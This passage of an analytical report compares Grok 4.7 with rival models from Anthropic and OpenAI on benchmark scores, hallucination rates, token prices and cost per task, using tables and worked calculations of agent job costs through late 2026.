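The rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly. Grok 4.7 did not correctly answer 53% of the questions. It gave a wrong answer to 29% of those, or about 15% of all the questions, compared with about 18% for Grok 4.6. For the rest of the questions they did not answer correctly, the models gave a partial answer or declined to answer.

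Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives Grok 4.7 a net score of about 32. The same calculation gives 30 for Grok 4.6, which matches the figure Artificial Analysis published. The test consists of separate factual questions, so the 47% accuracy can't show that Grok 4.7 loses consistency over long chains of reasoning, although Cross also treats it as evidence of this. As Cross points out, a wrong fact early in a long job can spoil the later steps, but the test doesn't measure how often this happens.

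In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that most leading models could answer, and most scores fell. On the new version, Grok 4.6 at xhigh had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 40%, so the 29% hallucination rate measured for Grok 4.7 in September may be too low by the new standard. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%. If Grok 4.7 is about as accurate as Grok 4.6, it trails Fable 5.1 by more than 20 percentage points, which amounts to about two points on the Intelligence Index.

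### Whether Grok 4.7 comes near its rivals

Musk lowered his expectations for Grok 4.7 before its release. In August he predicted that it would "exceed all current models", according to Axios. Opus 5 was already on sale, and Grok 4.7 did not exceed it on the Index, AA-Briefcase or CursorBench. Musk later expected Grok 4.7 to be roughly on par with Opus 5, which was more accurate. The two models were roughly on par on AA-Briefcase, where a difference of about five points means each model should win about half the time, and on CursorBench, where Opus 5's best score was only 0.3 points higher.

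Musk has also ranked Grok third for agentic coding. That matches SpaceXAI's launch chart, in which Grok 4.7 came third of five models on CursorBench, behind Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. It may be further behind on other kinds of coding. FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's changes, and Grok 4.6 passed only one time in five.

In *Open*, Pillai placed Grok 4.7 within reach of both Opus 5 and Sol. That is if anything too cautious about Sol, because Grok is well ahead of it in office and legal work and about level overall. Grok does come close to Opus 5 in office projects and the kind of coding that Cursor tests, but the claim is too generous overall. Opus 5 leads by nine points on the Index, more than twice the improvement from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7.

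A company would probably notice little difference between Grok 4.7 and Opus 5 when using them for presentations, spreadsheets or changes to its own code. A laboratory that wants an agent to carry out research has more reason to pay for Opus 5, or to use Sol, which outscored Grok 4.6 by 19 percentage points on research tasks and 16 on physics.

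## Cheaper successors from OpenAI and Anthropic

Grok 4.7 kept its full price advantage for one day, until 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. At the new rates, a long agent job that uses the same number of tokens costs 36% more on Grok than on GPT-6 Sol, and only 19% less than on Opus 5.5. By November, OpenAI's newest Sol model scored 22 points higher than Grok on the Intelligence Index at about an eighth of the cost per task.

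### The new token prices

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Sol twice without changing the input and output rates. It halved the cached rate with GPT-6.1 Sol, a week after GPT-6 Sol came out (*Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*), and kept that rate for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Willison lists the September prices, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists the November ones.

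| Model | Released | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | $2 | $0.50 | $6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

Grok still has the lowest output rate, but its cached rate is now at least 2.5 times the others'. The next table applies these prices to the two token mixes used earlier for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, again without cache-write charges.

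| Tokens | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's mix** | | | | |
| 900,000 cached input | $0.45 | $0.18 | $0.09 | $0.18 |
| 100,000 new input | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| 17,500 output | $0.11 | $0.18 | $0.18 | $0.35 |
| Total | $0.76 | $0.56 | $0.47 | $0.93 |
| **Blended mix, total** | $1.35 | $1.54 | $1.47 | $2.94 |

On the agent's mix, Grok costs 7 cents less than GPT-6 Sol for output but 27 cents more for cached input. On the blended mix, which has far more output, Grok is still 12% cheaper. The two models cost the same when a job produces 75 output tokens for every 1,000 cached tokens it reads. At that ratio, Grok also cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-6 Sol's rates are exactly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The jobs for which SpaceXAI's half-price claim held on 21 September are therefore the ones on which Grok still matched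 or beat OpenAI's price a day later.

Cache writes narrow the gap a little. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic cut its write rate from $6.25 to $5, which brings the agent's job on Opus 5.5 to $1.03. GPT-6.2 Sol's write rate is $2.50 for 30 minutes of storage and $5 for 12 hours. The job costs $0.52 with 30-minute storage and $0.77 with 12-hour storage, and the latter is a cent more than on Grok.

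In longer jobs, even Opus 5.5 can cost less than Grok. In the earlier example, where an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record on every turn, 100 turns of input cost $2.68 on Grok and $1.39 on Opus 5.5, before write charges. Grok's output is $14 cheaper per million tokens, so Grok would be cheaper overall only if the agent generated more than about 92,000 output tokens, or 920 per turn.

Grok is also at a disadvantage with long prompts because its rates double above 200,000 tokens, while GPT-6.2 Sol's stay the same up to 272,000. Between those two lengths, the agent's job costs $1.51 on Grok and $0.47 on GPT-6.2 Sol. Above 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cached rates and raises the output rate by half, but the job still costs only $0.84.

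### Whether the releases were a response to Grok

Neither company could have developed its model in the day after Grok 4.7's launch. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. GPT-6 Sol belongs to a family that OpenAI had begun releasing earlier in September with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's.

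A company can change a price much faster than it can train a model, so Grok could still have influenced the prices. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports, however, that OpenAI credited better caching and more efficient inference (running a trained model). A spokesperson told Franzen that the new rates were permanent, unlike the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Sol costs the same as Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model whose rates of $2 for input and $10 for output Anthropic had made permanent in August. Sonnet 5 is therefore at least as plausible a reference point for OpenAI as Grok, whose output costs $6. SpaceXAI had also charged $2/$6 for Grok since July, so if these rates put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, that pressure began well before Grok 4.7.

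*Ralentir l'IA ?* (Sampaolo, 2026), a post on a French web agency's blog, presents OpenAI's release as a reply to Anthropic's, which came out 90 minutes earlier. Willison put the interval at about an hour and called the new prices a "price war". That describes the result fairly but isn't evidence of what either company intended. The documented facts are consistent with both releases having already been planned.

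SpaceXAI, meanwhile, had kept the price per token the same from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7, although the new model is larger. Sampaolo cites Musk's figures of 1.5 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) for Grok 4.6 and 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7, an increase of 40%.

### GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol in September

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol four weeks before version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, so GPT-6 Sol's results are best compared with Grok's September results, from the 4.3 series. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives the costs for OpenAI's models and the score differences used to calculate the scores for the two newer Sol models. Sampaolo gives Grok 4.7's score, presumably at xhigh.

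| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 46 | $3.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 52 | $0.72 |

Grok 4.7 cost about three and a half times as much per task as GPT-6 Sol and scored slightly lower. But GPT-6 Sol was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) describes the release as a price cut presented as a model launch, and the costs support this. GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost about $1.00 per task at half its token price, so GPT-6 Sol's saving came entirely from the lower rates.

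OpenAI's own coding results also show little progress. GPT-6 Sol scored 68.8% at max effort on DeepSWE v1.1. SpaceXAI had listed 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 71.0% for Grok 4.7 on the same test. The companies may have used different harnesses, but these figures are no reason to expect better coding from GPT-6 Sol than from Grok 4.7.

GPT-6.1 Sol brought a larger improvement and cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, although it generated about 10% to 30% more output tokens. The lower price for cached input could explain the whole 33-cent saving only if cached input made up at least $0.66 of GPT-6 Sol's $1.05 cost per task. If it made up less, GPT-6.1 Sol must also have taken fewer turns or had more of its input billed at the cached rate.

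Grok 4.7 still had a lower hallucination rate than OpenAI's successors. Artificial Analysis measured 29% for Grok 4.7 at launch, compared with 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 60% for GPT-6 Sol.

### Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on version 5

Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Grok 4.7 all have results from version 5 of the Index:

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, low | 31 | $2.92 |
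| Grok 4.7, high | 35 | $6.18 |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 35 | $7.77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, top setting | 57 | About $0.94 |

The GPT-6.2 Sol figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts Sol's cost at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's. Astra cost $6.24 per task on version 5. Artificial Analysis published the score of 58 for Opus 5.5 at max when it launched version 5, so the costs measured alongside that score should be from version 5 too.

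At low effort, Opus 5.5 matched Grok 4.7's best score and cost 84% less than Grok at high effort. At max effort, Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher than Grok at xhigh and cost 29% more. GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher and cost less than Grok at every effort setting. Even at low effort, Grok cost about three times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol.

Token prices explain only a small part of the difference. If both models used the same number of tokens in the agent's mix, Grok would cost 1.6 times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, but at xhigh it cost about eight times as much. Grok must have used far more tokens, been billed at its doubled rates for long prompts, or had less of its input cached. The earlier measurements of Grok 4.7's output and turns suggest that heavier token use is the main reason.

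Anthropic also attributes part of Opus 5.5's saving to lower token use, and estimates in *Claude Opus 5.5* that typical work costs 40% less than on Opus 5. On the agent's mix, the new rates alone cut the bill by 33%, from $1.39 to $0.93, so the model would need to use about 10% fewer tokens to reach 40%. On the blended mix, where cached input matters less, it would need about 21% fewer.

The saving depends on the effort setting. In September, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the 40% saving held at the default setting, but that at max Opus 5.5 cost more than Opus 5. On version 5 of the Index, however, Opus 5.5 was 15% cheaper than Opus 5 when both ran at max. When Willison asked Opus 5.5 at max for a simple drawing, it twice reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens while still reasoning and returned nothing, at a cost of $2.56 each time. This was only one prompt, so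 it is weak evidence about other work.

The new models' costs also imply an upper limit on their task times. The $0.98 that Opus 5.5 cost per task at low effort pays for at most 49,000 output tokens, which would take at most about 11 minutes at the 72 to 78 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Opus 5. Grok 4.7 at high effort took 20.5 minutes for the same score. Opus 5.5 may be faster than Opus 5, since Willison's failed attempts took nearly 20 minutes, which implies at least 107 tokens per second.

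By the same method, GPT-6.2 Sol generated at most 94,000 output tokens per task, which would take 20 minutes at the 78 tokens per second measured for Grok 4.6. If output made up the same share of its bill as in the agent's mix, it generated about 35,000 tokens, which would take under 8 minutes. Grok 4.7 at xhigh took 25.0 minutes. The GPT-6.2 Sol figures are estimates from cost, and its tasks could take more or less time depending on its actual speed.

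### The position by December

Two months after releasing Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI had neither replaced it nor raised its price. In late November, Artificial Analysis listed 15 SpaceXAI models, none newer than Grok 4.7. The highest blended price on the list was $1.35 per million tokens, the same as Grok 4.7's blended price at launch.

Grok 4.7's rivals had moved further ahead. Artificial Analysis tracks which models score highest at each cost per task, and in mid-November all of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. For every Grok setting, another company's model scored at least as high at the same or lower cost.

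Even OpenAI's most expensive GPT-6.2 model has a lower cached input rate than Grok. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, but its cached input costs $0.40, down from $1 on GPT-6 Astra.

Grok's fast variant faces similar competition. OpenAI sells a fast mode of GPT-6.2 Sol at twice the standard price and an "ultrafast" mode at three times the standard price, which rises to six times after 28 February 2027. If those multiples also apply to cached input, the agent's job costs $0.93 in fast mode and $1.40 in ultrafast, compared with $1.51 on fast Grok. Customers who can wait pay half the standard price for batch processing, or about $0.23 for the same job if the discount also covers cached input.

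SpaceXAI could match GPT-6.2 Sol's token price on the agent's mix by lowering its cached rate from $0.50 to about $0.18, but Grok 4.7 would still cost more per task. At xhigh, Grok 4.7 generated an estimated 117,000 output tokens per Index task in November. At its standard rate, those tokens alone cost about $0.70, three-quarters as much as the whole task on GPT-6.2 Sol.
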